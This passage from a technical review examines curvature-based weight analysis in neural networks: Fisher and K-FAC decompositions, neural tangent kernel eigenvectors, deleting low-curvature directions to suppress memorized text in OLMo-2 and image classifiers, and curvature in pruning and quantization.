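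The results on real models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. One direction mattered most where the text reads "Once upon" and the next word is "a", and another where "Thank" precedes "you". They picked the ten examples they discuss, but report that most of the 100 directions seemed interpretable. In an image network, the error was lower, at 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret and 40% were unused.

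Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, had already taken a similar approach with the Fisher matrix. They computed a separate matrix $F(x)$ for each input, which measures how much a small weight change $d$ alters the predictions on that input:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,d^\top F(x)\,d,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then approximated every $F(x)$ as a sum of shared components $h_jh_j^\top$, with a non-negative coefficient for each. The directions $h_j$ need not be perpendicular, and several can contribute to the same input.

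Matena and Raffel applied this to a language model with 360 million parameters on tasks such as judging sentiment and answering trivia questions. The components corresponded to recognizable strategies, and the method handled behaviors with several contributing factors better than clustering gradients or sparse autoencoders, which search a model's activations for sparse features. They compressed the matrices by random projection, which normally loses the location of a direction in the weights. They recovered the locations by assuming that each direction involves relatively few weights, then used them to selectively disrupt individual components. Nobody has a list of the strategies this model really uses, so it is unknown how many the method missed.

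### Eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

Other researchers have kept the eigenvectors and looked at them from the side of the data. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with one row for every combination of example and output. For squared error, the Gauss-Newton matrix is $J^\top J/n$. The empirical neural tangent kernel is

$$K = JJ^\top,$$

which has one row per example and output instead of one per weight. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from the factor $n$. If $a$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then $J^\top a$ is the matching eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The entries of $a$ show how strongly each example contributes to that curvature direction, which makes it easier to compare with a feature. For cross-entropy, the correspondence requires an additional weighting of the outputs.

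*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) showed kernel eigenvectors of image models as pictures. The fourth eigenvector seemed to represent an image's dominant color and the fifth its horizontal edges, but these are impressions rather than comparisons with known features.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, compared the kernel's eigenvectors with known features in two toy models. The first compresses 50 features into 10 or 40 dimensions and reconstructs them. In every case tested, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, and with suitable weighting the leading eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one.

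This success is weaker evidence than it seems. The network has one output per feature, so 50 large eigenvalues could reflect 50 outputs, just as a ten-class classifier has about ten outliers. Lin also represented each feature by a pattern that is non-zero only for its own output, which makes the target patterns perpendicular by construction. The match also depended on how Lin weighted the kernel. The loss gave each feature 80% of the importance of the one before, and when Lin weighted the kernel in the same way, as the theory recommends, only the more important features appeared. Lin got the nearly complete match with a milder weighting, chosen after trying several.

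The second model adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives the remainder after division by 29. It first memorizes the training examples and later switches abruptly to a general solution, a change known as grokking. The general solution uses periodic functions of $a$ and $b$. After training, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues.

The individual eigenvectors in the first group did not match the waves, so Lin had to rotate them within the group, sorting them by how smoothly they changed between neighboring numbers. This recovered all 56 waves, 28 in $a$ alone and 28 in $b$ alone. But those waves can be combined into *any* function of $a$ alone or of $b$ alone that averages to zero. The group therefore shows that the network treats the two numbers separately, and would contain the waves even if the network used some other representation. The group was also present before training.

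The second group of eigenvectors is better evidence. It appeared at grokking, when its eigenvalues jumped, and approximately contained the waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. Only the eigenvalues changed abruptly, because the eigenvectors had started to line up with these waves well before then. The task requires the sum but not the difference. The network produces both because it squares its hidden units, which multiplies waves in $a$ by waves in $b$, and each product contains waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. The eigenvectors therefore contained a by-product of the known mechanism that the correct answers alone would not predict.

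Lin later applied the method to a language model, using children's stories as input. For one eigenvector in layer 16, the 20 strongest examples all continued with an infinitive verb, and for one in layer 15, they all continued with a past-tense verb. Lin chose these eigenvectors because they were easy to interpret. The strongest examples can also be misleading. In GPT2-small, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues found a direction whose strongest examples mostly contained the word "Hawk", but this did not explain the examples with intermediate values.

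Some of these results may not need curvature. Lin shows that for the final layer's weights, the kernel reduces to the inner products of the activations entering that layer, so its eigenvectors are the ones that uncentered PCA would find. The same is true, up to a fixed factor, of the output weights of an MLP block that no other block follows. In such layers, an interpretable eigenvector is evidence about the activations, and the gradients add no information.

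### Grouping weight components by mechanism

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most direct comparison between curvature and an alternative method, parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a version that uses rank-one components and learns a function that estimates how much each component matters for a given input. Researchers then have to group the components, because a mechanism may consist of several.

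In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped the pieces of 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, changing only the measure of similarity between pieces. Coactivation treats two pieces as similar if they matter on the same inputs, while Fisher cosine compares the directions in which they change the output. Before running the test, Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine would do better than coactivation and at least match K-FAC.

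The main score was the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The second, the pair score, is the probability that two pieces from the same mechanism look more similar than two pieces from different mechanisms, so 0.5 is chance level. Mayner also ran a benchmark of 27 artificial decompositions with a planted grouping.

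| Similarity measure | Rand index, published networks | Pair score, published networks | Rand index, planted groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On the published networks, coactivation recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly and Fisher cosine did no better than chance. K-FAC scored 0.80 on the five networks decomposed with a newer, variational method, but its overall average implies a mean of only about 0.06 on the other fifteen.

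K-FAC's high pair score shows that it contains information about mechanisms. It can still produce poor groups because pairs from different mechanisms far outnumber pairs from the same one. For example, 200 pieces in 100 groups of two form 100 matching pairs and 19,800 non-matching pairs. At a pair score of 0.94, more than 1,000 wrong pairs would look more similar than a typical correct one.

Fisher cosine measures how a piece affects the output and ignores when the piece is active. Two pieces that respond to unrelated inputs therefore look alike if they push the output in the same direction. Mayner reproduced this failure in artificial cases, where coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher cosine when the pieces had identical effects and independent triggers. Fisher cosine scored higher in the planted benchmark, but coactivation could not have done well there because it contained no information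 about the correct groups.

The published networks may also favor coactivation. The benchmark labels mechanisms by the feature they serve, and pieces that serve the same feature will usually matter on the same inputs. A network in which separate mechanisms are often active together would be a harder test.

Mayner then compared the measures on a language model with 67 million parameters. Its true mechanisms are unknown, so Mayner tested how well the model preserved its predictions when only some of the groups were active. Coactivation did best. K-FAC and Fisher cosine were about equally far behind, and both did worse than a control that ignored direction. In one example, the model had to continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Activating only the groups selected through coactivation restored 99.9% of the log-probability lost when everything was switched off, while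 activating only those selected through K-FAC restored 0.1%. Removing the K-FAC groups disrupted unrelated text less, but those groups also mattered much less for the behavior being studied.

These experiments test curvature as a measure of similarity between pieces that another method had already found. They do not test whether the steepest eigenvectors of the whole network align with its mechanisms, or whether the flat ones do not. Researchers could test this in the same small networks by moving the weights a short distance along each leading eigenvector and counting how many of the known mechanisms change.

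## Deleting low-curvature weights to remove memorized text

Memorized text is a convenient target for weight edits because it is easy to check whether a language model recites a given passage word for word, whereas nobody has a complete list of the model's mechanisms. Researchers can choose weight directions by their curvature, delete them, and count the passages the model can still complete. Merullo and colleagues deleted the flattest directions, although earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature.

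### Curvature around single examples

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) held an image classifier's weights fixed and measured how sharply the loss on one image curves as its pixels change. Their score is $\operatorname{tr}(H_x^2)$, where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel. They estimated the score with ten vectors of random signs and averaged it over training.

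Feldman and Zhang measured memorization directly by training thousands of networks on different parts of a dataset. An image's memorization score is the chance that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when the image was left out. If the two chances are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. A later comparison of memorization scores with curvature scores gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 0.72 on ImageNet.

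Those cosine similarities are less impressive than they look, because curvature scores are never negative, memorization scores rarely are, and cosine similarity does not subtract the averages. Two unrelated lists of numbers drawn from the same exponential distribution would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Garg and colleagues note that the overall match does not show that the two scores agree on individual images.

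In a more direct test, they randomly changed 1% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result. A mislabeled image had higher curvature than a correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time, and 92.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 90.9% and 84.3%. A rival method, which measures how soon a network forgets an image when training continues on other data, did better on CIFAR-100.

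Averaging over training matters a great deal. An older method that measured curvature only at the end of training, and in a single direction, reached a cosine of 0.17 on CIFAR-100. In a 2023 version of the paper, Garg and colleagues traced the problem to confident predictions. Curvature around the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell as its predictions became more confident. With two classes, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$. The most memorized images stayed above the average throughout, but the loss of a finished network can be fairly flat around an example it has memorized well.

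Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason. They proved, under several assumptions, that

$$|\text{mem}(i)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Curv}(i)\big] + c,$$

where $\text{mem}(i)$ is the memorization score of example $i$, $L$ is the largest possible loss, and $\operatorname{Curv}(i)$ is the trace of the input Hessian in networks trained without that example. The constant $c$ is the weak point. One of its terms is about $4m\gamma/L$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ bounds the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. With 50,000 examples, a gap of $L/200{,}000$ is enough to bring $c$ to 1. Memorization scores never exceed 1, so the inequality then holds whatever the curvature is, and networks that memorize have much larger gaps than that.

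The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 groups by memorization score and plotted the highest curvature in each group. The points lay close to a straight line on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, except near the ends. Because the plot shows only the highest curvature in each group, many strongly memorized images could still have low curvature.

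Two works from 2026 suggest that the size of the curvature is at best a rough guide to memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* finds that an image generator begins to memorize at the point in training when curvature on new images separates from curvature on training images, but that an individual image's curvature does not reflect how often the model copies it. In *On the Geometry of Memorization*, Bathula examined second-order variation in a network's internal representations. Regular and random labels both produced a lot of it, but it was spread smoothly with regular labels and concentrated in a few sharp spikes with random ones.

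All of these studies moved the inputs, while a weight edit moves the weights. Merullo and colleagues say the distinction is unimportant for their argument, and in the first layer of a network there is some support for this. Suppose the layer computes $s = Wx$, and let $H_s$ be the Hessian of one example's loss with respect to $s$. Then

$$\operatorname{tr} H_x = \operatorname{tr}(W^\top H_s W), \qquad \operatorname{tr} H_W = |x|^2 \operatorname{tr} H_s,$$

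where $H_W$ is the Hessian with respect to the layer's weights. Both grow with $H_s$, so an example that is sharp in one sense tends to be sharp in the other. The formulas do not extend to the later layers, which are the ones Merullo and colleagues edited in their language models.

### Why memorization can look flat on average

Even if memorized examples are sharp in weight space too, averaging curvature over many examples can hide that sharpness. With 10,000 examples, a direction with curvature 50 for one of them and 0 for the rest has an average curvature of 0.005, while a direction with curvature 1 for every example has an average of 1.

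Averaging over examples dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average", but one example's contribution to the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so no other example can cancel it. The contribution is small in the average but still present, and measuring on the right examples would make it large again.

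K-FAC underestimates the curvature of rare mechanisms, so it can make such a direction look even flatter, here with an estimated curvature of $50/10{,}000^2$, or $5\times10^{-7}$. This error probably helps the edit, because it makes rarely used components more likely to fall among the flat directions that the edit deletes.

The average also hides how many examples contribute to the curvature. A direction with curvature 1 for 50 examples out of 10,000 and zero for the rest has the same average, 0.005, as one with curvature 50 for a single example. The first might belong to a rule that applies to few inputs, and the second to one memorized passage.

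Memorized text may also look flat for a second reason. A language model assigns a probability near 1 to each token in a passage it can recite, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny and the passage contributes little curvature even on its own. A direction could then be flat because of these high probabilities rather than because the curvature is averaged over thousands of other examples. Comparing the curvature of single memorized and ordinary passages, in the same model and with respect to the weights, would distinguish between the two explanations.

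### The edit, step by step

Merullo and colleagues worked with OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose training text is public. The edit of the version with seven billion weights goes as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of its training text, in stretches of 512. At the MLP weight matrices, record the activations coming in and the gradients coming back, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions.
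2. Average these into the activation matrix $A$ and the gradient matrix $S$ of K-FAC, and compute their eigenvectors $u_j$ and $v_i$, with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$ and $\sigma_i$.
3. Rewrite each weight matrix $W$ in this basis. The coefficient $c_{ij} = v_i^\top W u_j$ says how much of the component $v_iu_j^\top$ the matrix contains.
4. Rank all the pairs by their estimated curvature $\sigma_i\alpha_j$, and keep them from the top until they hold 60% of the total.
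5. Set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers.

Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean deleting most of the components. In the earlier four-component K-FAC example, the curvatures were 12, 3, 0.4 and 0.1. The first is 77% of the total, so the rule would keep it and delete the other three.

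The ranking also ignores the coefficients. To second order, deleting a component changes the loss by $\tfrac12\,\sigma_i\alpha_j\,c_{ij}^2$, ignoring the slope and interactions between components. Deleting a component with curvature 0.4 and coefficient 5 raises the loss by 5, while deleting one with curvature 12 and coefficient 0.5 raises it by only 1.5. A ranking by expected damage would therefore favor keeping the first component, despite its lower curvature. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a planned replication by omrifahn, proposes comparing the original ranking with one based on $\sigma_i\alpha_jc_{ij}^2$. The project provides code and lists the published figures as its expected results, but it has not yet reported results of its own.

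Before deleting any weights, Merullo and colleagues tested whether memorized text activates the flattest directions more strongly than other text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorized text, while activations along the steepest tenth were 26% stronger for other text. The test projected activations onto the eigenvectors of $A$ alone, so gradients affected only the order of the directions. Those eigenvectors were computed from typical training text, which must be strong along the leading ones by construction. Any unusual text might therefore activate the flat directions more, whether or not the model has memorized it, so a fair control would be equally unusual text that the model has not memorized.

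### What the language model could no longer recite

For the main test, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages in which the model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. They used half to choose settings and half for evaluation. They also collected 512 well-known historical quotations, used only for evaluation, and had the model supply the last eight tokens of each.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that finds and switches off individual weights whose removal raises the loss on a list of passages to forget but not on other text. They also tried plain singular value decomposition (SVD), splitting a weight matrix into rank-one pieces and dropping the smallest. The percentages are the shares of texts that each model completed exactly. Perplexity, measured on ordinary text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

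| Edit | 7B: passages | 7B: quotations | 7B: perplexity | 1B: passages | 1B: quotations | 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

BalancedSubnet, which had learned to suppress one set of passages, left most of the quotations intact, whereas the K-FAC edit suppressed most of both. After a memorized prompt, the BalancedSubnet model often repeated a single word, while the K-FAC model usually wrote something plausible. The K-FAC model still recited the start of the US Constitution, but no longer recited the line that follows "Double, double toil and trouble".

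The edit also raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss per token. That is considerable damage to ordinary prediction for an edit to three layers.

Exact recitation is also a fragile measure, because the model has to get 48 tokens in a row right to complete a passage. With a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would complete only about 3.1% of the passages. A modest loss of accuracy per token could therefore produce the headline figure. The quotations are better evidence because they require only eight tokens. At 93% per token, the model would complete 56% of them, but it completed only 16.1%.

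The results are similar when near misses are counted. The edited model still reproduced 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotations when a completion had to match at least three-quarters of the original, allowing for inserted and missing tokens.

### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited model on standard benchmarks and expressed each score as a share of the original model's:

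| Kind of task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

"From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature" interprets this as a spectrum from reasoning to memorization. It suggests that facts and arithmetic rely on specialized directions in weight space, even when the model has not memorized the particular question.

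One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same solution as the original, with 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Some of its other answers differed more from the original's. Its overall score on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a broad exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed.

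The ranges in the table cover a selection of benchmarks, and the full results are more uneven. The score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is only 40% of its original value, and the score on object counting fell to 63% of its original value. The largest gain in reasoning was on Boolean expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. That is 12 more correct answers out of 250, which may be partly due to chance.

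Tasks also differ in how far an edit can lower their scores. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions still gets half of them right, whereas guessing almost never produces the right sum or name. If an edit halved a model's ability on every task, the model would keep 50% of its score on an arithmetic test but 83% on the Boolean test, where its score would fall from 76.4% to 63.2%. This effect exaggerates the contrast in the table but doesn't account for it, because the edited model lost almost nothing on most of the reasoning tasks, even after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

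Length is another possible explanation, but only a partial one. A long calculation, like a long recitation, fails if one step goes wrong, but the arithmetic tasks include two-digit addition and subtraction, which have very short answers, as do most factual questions.

Deleting the weights reduced accuracy on rare facts more than on common ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original value. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by an indirect measure of frequency from a different OLMo model, so the order is approximate.

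The averaging argument predicts this pattern, which limits what the edit can be used for. Few inputs depend on any given rare fact or memorized passage, so both end up near the flat end of the spectrum. On a set of factual questions, BalancedSubnet kept 97% of the original score and the K-FAC edit kept 74%. On GSM8K, they kept 90% and 66%, respectively. The broader effect that let the K-FAC edit suppress unseen quotations also seems to remove other specialized knowledge.

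### Wrong labels in an image model

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose what the model must memorize. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. No general rule predicts those labels, so the model could fit them only by memorizing each one. The researchers then edited the MLPs in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

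| | Original model | K-FAC edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled images given their wrong training label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabeled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

Here the edit improved the model. It removed nearly all of the memorized labels, and the model then usually gave the correct answer, even though training had never supplied it for those images. The network must already have been able to recognize them, with the memorized labels overriding that ability. The edit undid part of the harm from the wrong labels; a model trained without them reached 77.2% accuracy on new images.

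In the classifier, everything the researchers planted in the low-curvature weights was wrong, so deleting it was bound to help if the method worked. But a language model's low-curvature weights are also used to recall facts, such as the names of chief executives, and to do arithmetic, so deleting them can remove useful abilities.

### How much of the effect comes from curvature

SVD uses only the weights, without any text, activations or gradients. On the larger language model it did nearly as well as K-FAC. The two differed by 1.4 percentage points on the quotations, or about seven out of 512, and SVD had slightly better perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest pieces of a weight matrix may happen to line up with the directions in which its inputs vary most, which are also the leading eigenvectors of $A$. They did not test this directly.

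K-FAC outperforms SVD more clearly on the smaller language model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%, and on the image model, where both methods edited the same two layers. Curvature therefore appears to provide information that weight size alone does not, though how much depends on the model. On the larger language model, the best SVD edit changed only layer 21 while K-FAC changed layers 23 to 25, so it is hard to tell which method orders components better. A fair comparison would edit the same layers with both methods and tune both to the same perplexity.

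The K-FAC statistics need no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and checked how well each suppressed those passages. Goodfire, where they work, acknowledges this in its plain-language account, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. A researcher who had only the curvature would not have known to edit layers 23 to 25, so the method locates memorization within a layer's spectrum only after someone has found the right layers by other means.

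The paper and Goodfire's plain-language account also differ on the passages behind the 3.4% figure. The paper describes them as unseen by either method, but Goodfire describes them as passages both methods were trained on. Both sources describe the quotations as unseen, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

### A test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently checked the central claim in much smaller networks, without K-FAC. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, they trained ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lies along the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and measured accuracy as $k$ increased.

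One experiment added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, both from training and new, while the network still got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together, and no choice of $k$ separated them. The separation is therefore real and not caused by K-FAC's errors, but it does not occur in every layer.

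In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs a wrong label. When they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labeled photographs, which requires already knowing which labels are wrong, the steep directions across the whole network favored the true labels over the memorized ones. When they included the mislabeled photographs, this separation held only in some individual layers.

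Merullo and colleagues did not have to filter their text in this way. A likely reason is that any one memorized passage is a tiny share of 20 million tokens, whereas a tenth of the labels is a large share. However, their image model also had 10% wrong labels, and they do not describe removing those images before computing the curvature. The two studies used different networks, layers and approximations, so it is unclear why one needed clean data more than the other.

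Bernstein and colleagues also examined whether memorized examples really have private, flat directions. For each eigenvector $u_k$ they computed the curvature $c_i$ that example $i$ contributes along it, and from these the participation ratio

$$\Psi_k = \frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all $n$ examples contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one does. In the first layer, the ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the steep end to the flat end, as the averaging argument predicts. Photographs dominated the steep end, and noise images dominated the flat end. But photographs with wrong labels contributed in the same proportion as correctly labeled ones all along the spectrum.

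They then deleted the steepest directions of one example's Fisher matrix. Deleting nine of these directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%. So the noise images share directions. Doing the same for a mislabeled photograph left the network's answers on the other mislabeled photographs almost unchanged, at 99.8%.

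Memorized examples may each use their own weight directions, whose curvature looks low once it is averaged over many examples, but this is at best part of the explanation. The noise images are concentrated in low-curvature directions, but individual images do not have separate directions there. The mislabeled photographs seem to interfere little with each other, yet they are not concentrated in low-curvature directions.

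The same group found a case where deletion partly restored a general ability. They trained a small transformer on linear regression examples, where the model has to infer a rule from the number pairs in its input. The model first learned to handle new rules, then overfitted to the fixed set used in training. Keeping only the steep directions of one MLP made the model worse on the training rules but better on new ones, closing about half the gap to its best earlier performance. The same operation on any other layer made the model worse at both.

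### Useful knowledge in the flat directions

Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a linear model that shows why useful knowledge disappears with the noise. Each example has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, random numbers that say nothing about the answer but help to tell the examples apart. Some training labels are wrong. Fitted to $n$ examples, the model uses the barcodes to reproduce the wrong labels, which hurts it on new data. Deleting the barcode part after training lowers the expected squared error by

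$$\Delta R = V\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the label noise. With $n-r=400$ and $d=100$, the gain is about a third of $V$.

This assumes that one can tell the barcodes from the informative features. In a linear model the curvature along a feature is simply its variance, and the barcodes have variance 1. An informative feature stands apart from them only if its variance exceeds

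$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

which is 1.5 in this example. Below that, the eigenvectors mix the feature with the barcodes, and any cut that removes the noise removes some of the feature too. When few labels are wrong, it is best to delete nothing. When many are, the best cut lies somewhere in the middle and gives up some real information.

The language model's losses look much the same. Like an informative feature with low variance, a fact that few texts mention can be correct and useful yet hard to distinguish from noise by its curvature. Merullo and colleagues similarly cannot rule out that the flat directions used for arithmetic hold precise, sophisticated machinery rather than memorized sums. This possibility is a warning for methods such as *CrispEdit* (2026), which write new facts into flat directions on the assumption that doing so overwrites little of value.

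### Whether the text is really gone

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased any memorized text, and they expect that it would tend to return after further training. Goodfire adds that the edit can change more than it should and that some memorized passages may survive it.

One of the researchers' own tests shows that some of the text was evidently still in the weights after the edit, though harder to extract. They varied where in a passage the prompt begins and ends, a known way of recovering text that a model seems to have lost. The average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, compared with rises from 19 to 35 and from 23 to 36 for two older methods. The researchers consider their method more robust, and in absolute terms it is, but the edited model's recitation doubled, which is a larger relative increase than with either older method.

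There is also a mathematical reason for caution, because curvature describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and setting thousands of coefficients to zero is a large change. Bernstein and colleagues do not explain why a local measurement should predict its effect. They also ignore interactions between layers, as K-FAC does, and warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

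An independent replication on a language model would settle several of these questions. One is planned, but it faces difficulties. According to its instructions, the paper does not say which layers of the smaller model to edit, so the project scales the layer numbers down in proportion. It also loads an older OLMo model than the paper used. A useful replication would also train the edited model briefly on unrelated text and then retest the same passages.

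## Other weight edits guided by curvature

Researchers also use curvature to shrink language models, to write new facts into them, and to shift a classifier's accuracy from one class to another. Merullo and colleagues deleted flat directions to remove memorized text, and the model lost rare facts along with it. All of these edits rely on the quadratic approximation of the loss, in which a change $d$ to the weights changes the loss by about

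$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d.$$

Near a minimum the first-order term is small, so the edit raises the loss by about half of $d^\top Hd$. A short step along a steep direction is enough to change the model's behavior, so an edit meant to preserve that behavior has to stay in flat directions.

### From Optimal Brain Damage to smaller language models

Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Under this approximation, deleting the weight $w_i$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, and the method deletes the weights with the smallest increases. Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) keeps the off-diagonal entries. As *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains, Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for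 each deletion, which reduces the increase in loss to $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$.

Compensation works perfectly in some cases. If a unit computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and its two inputs are always equal, deleting $w_1$ and adding its value to $w_2$ leaves the output unchanged. Compensation fails at the point $(1,1)$ of the two-weight network from earlier sections. Lowering $w_1$ by 1 and raising $w_2$ by 1 follows the flat direction there, so the quadratic approximation predicts no change in loss. But the product $w_1w_2$ becomes $0\times2=0$ and the loss rises to ½, the same as without compensation. The loss of the whole network is not quadratic in its weights, whereas the squared error in one layer's output is exactly quadratic in that layer's weights because the output is linear in them.

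The full Hessian of a language model is too large to invert, so current pruning methods usually work on one layer at a time and try to minimize the squared error in that layer's output. For each row of weights, the Hessian of this error is $2XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs (*OBS-Diff*, 2025). Up to a constant, this is K-FAC's activation matrix. SparseGPT saves computation by fixing the order of deletions in advance. Wanda scores weights by their size and the size of their inputs, and does not adjust the remaining weights to compensate for deletions (*Compression Trinity*, 2026). Neither method uses K-FAC's gradient matrix, so both treat a direction as flat only if its inputs are weak or rare, even when its output has no effect on later layers.

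If rare facts depend on directions with low average curvature, pruning should damage them early. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tested six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Removing more than 30% of the weights hurt the recall of facts, but the models could still learn a task from examples in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%. Merullo and colleagues found a similar ordering. However, smaller unpruned models showed the same contrast, so the cause may be a general loss of capacity rather than the particular directions that pruning removes.

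### How well curvature predicts the cost of rounding

Quantization stores each weight in only a few bits, so the edit $d$ is the rounding error. In the one-billion-weight model that Li and colleagues trained, the length of the rounding error was 16% of the weight vector's length at four bits and 70% at one bit.

GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in sequence and uses the layer's activation matrix to adjust those it has not yet rounded. Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, instead measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and the rounded model. This divergence is smallest at the original weights, so its gradient there is exactly zero even if training stopped early. Its Hessian there is the Fisher matrix, which they approximated with a Kronecker product that covers the layer's outputs as well as its inputs.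 They reported a divergence about 30% lower than GPTQ's. *GPTQ-2D* (2026), which computes the same rounding faster, found a similar gap at four bits, 0.023 compared with 0.033 for GPTQ. Accounting for how later layers respond to an error therefore helps, even for an edit this large.

Other methods approximate the Hessian more crudely. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) notes that they usually replace it with the Fisher matrix, and then replace that with the empirical Fisher. Some also keep only the diagonal, which *GuidedQuant* (2025) calls highly inaccurate.

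A direct test seemed to show that the quadratic estimate itself fails. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits. The loss rose by 0.100, while their second-order term predicted a fall of 0.00006. They concluded that rounding moves the weights too far for a local approximation to be accurate.

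Hu and colleagues' own measurements suggest a different explanation. They also moved the weights a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward their rounded values and recorded the loss at five values of $\lambda$ between 0.1% and 10%. The gradient term and the final loss determine a quadratic curve, $0.0009\lambda + 0.099\lambda^2$, which matches all five measurements to within 8%. The loss looks close to quadratic along this path, but with about 1,600 times the curvature they estimated.

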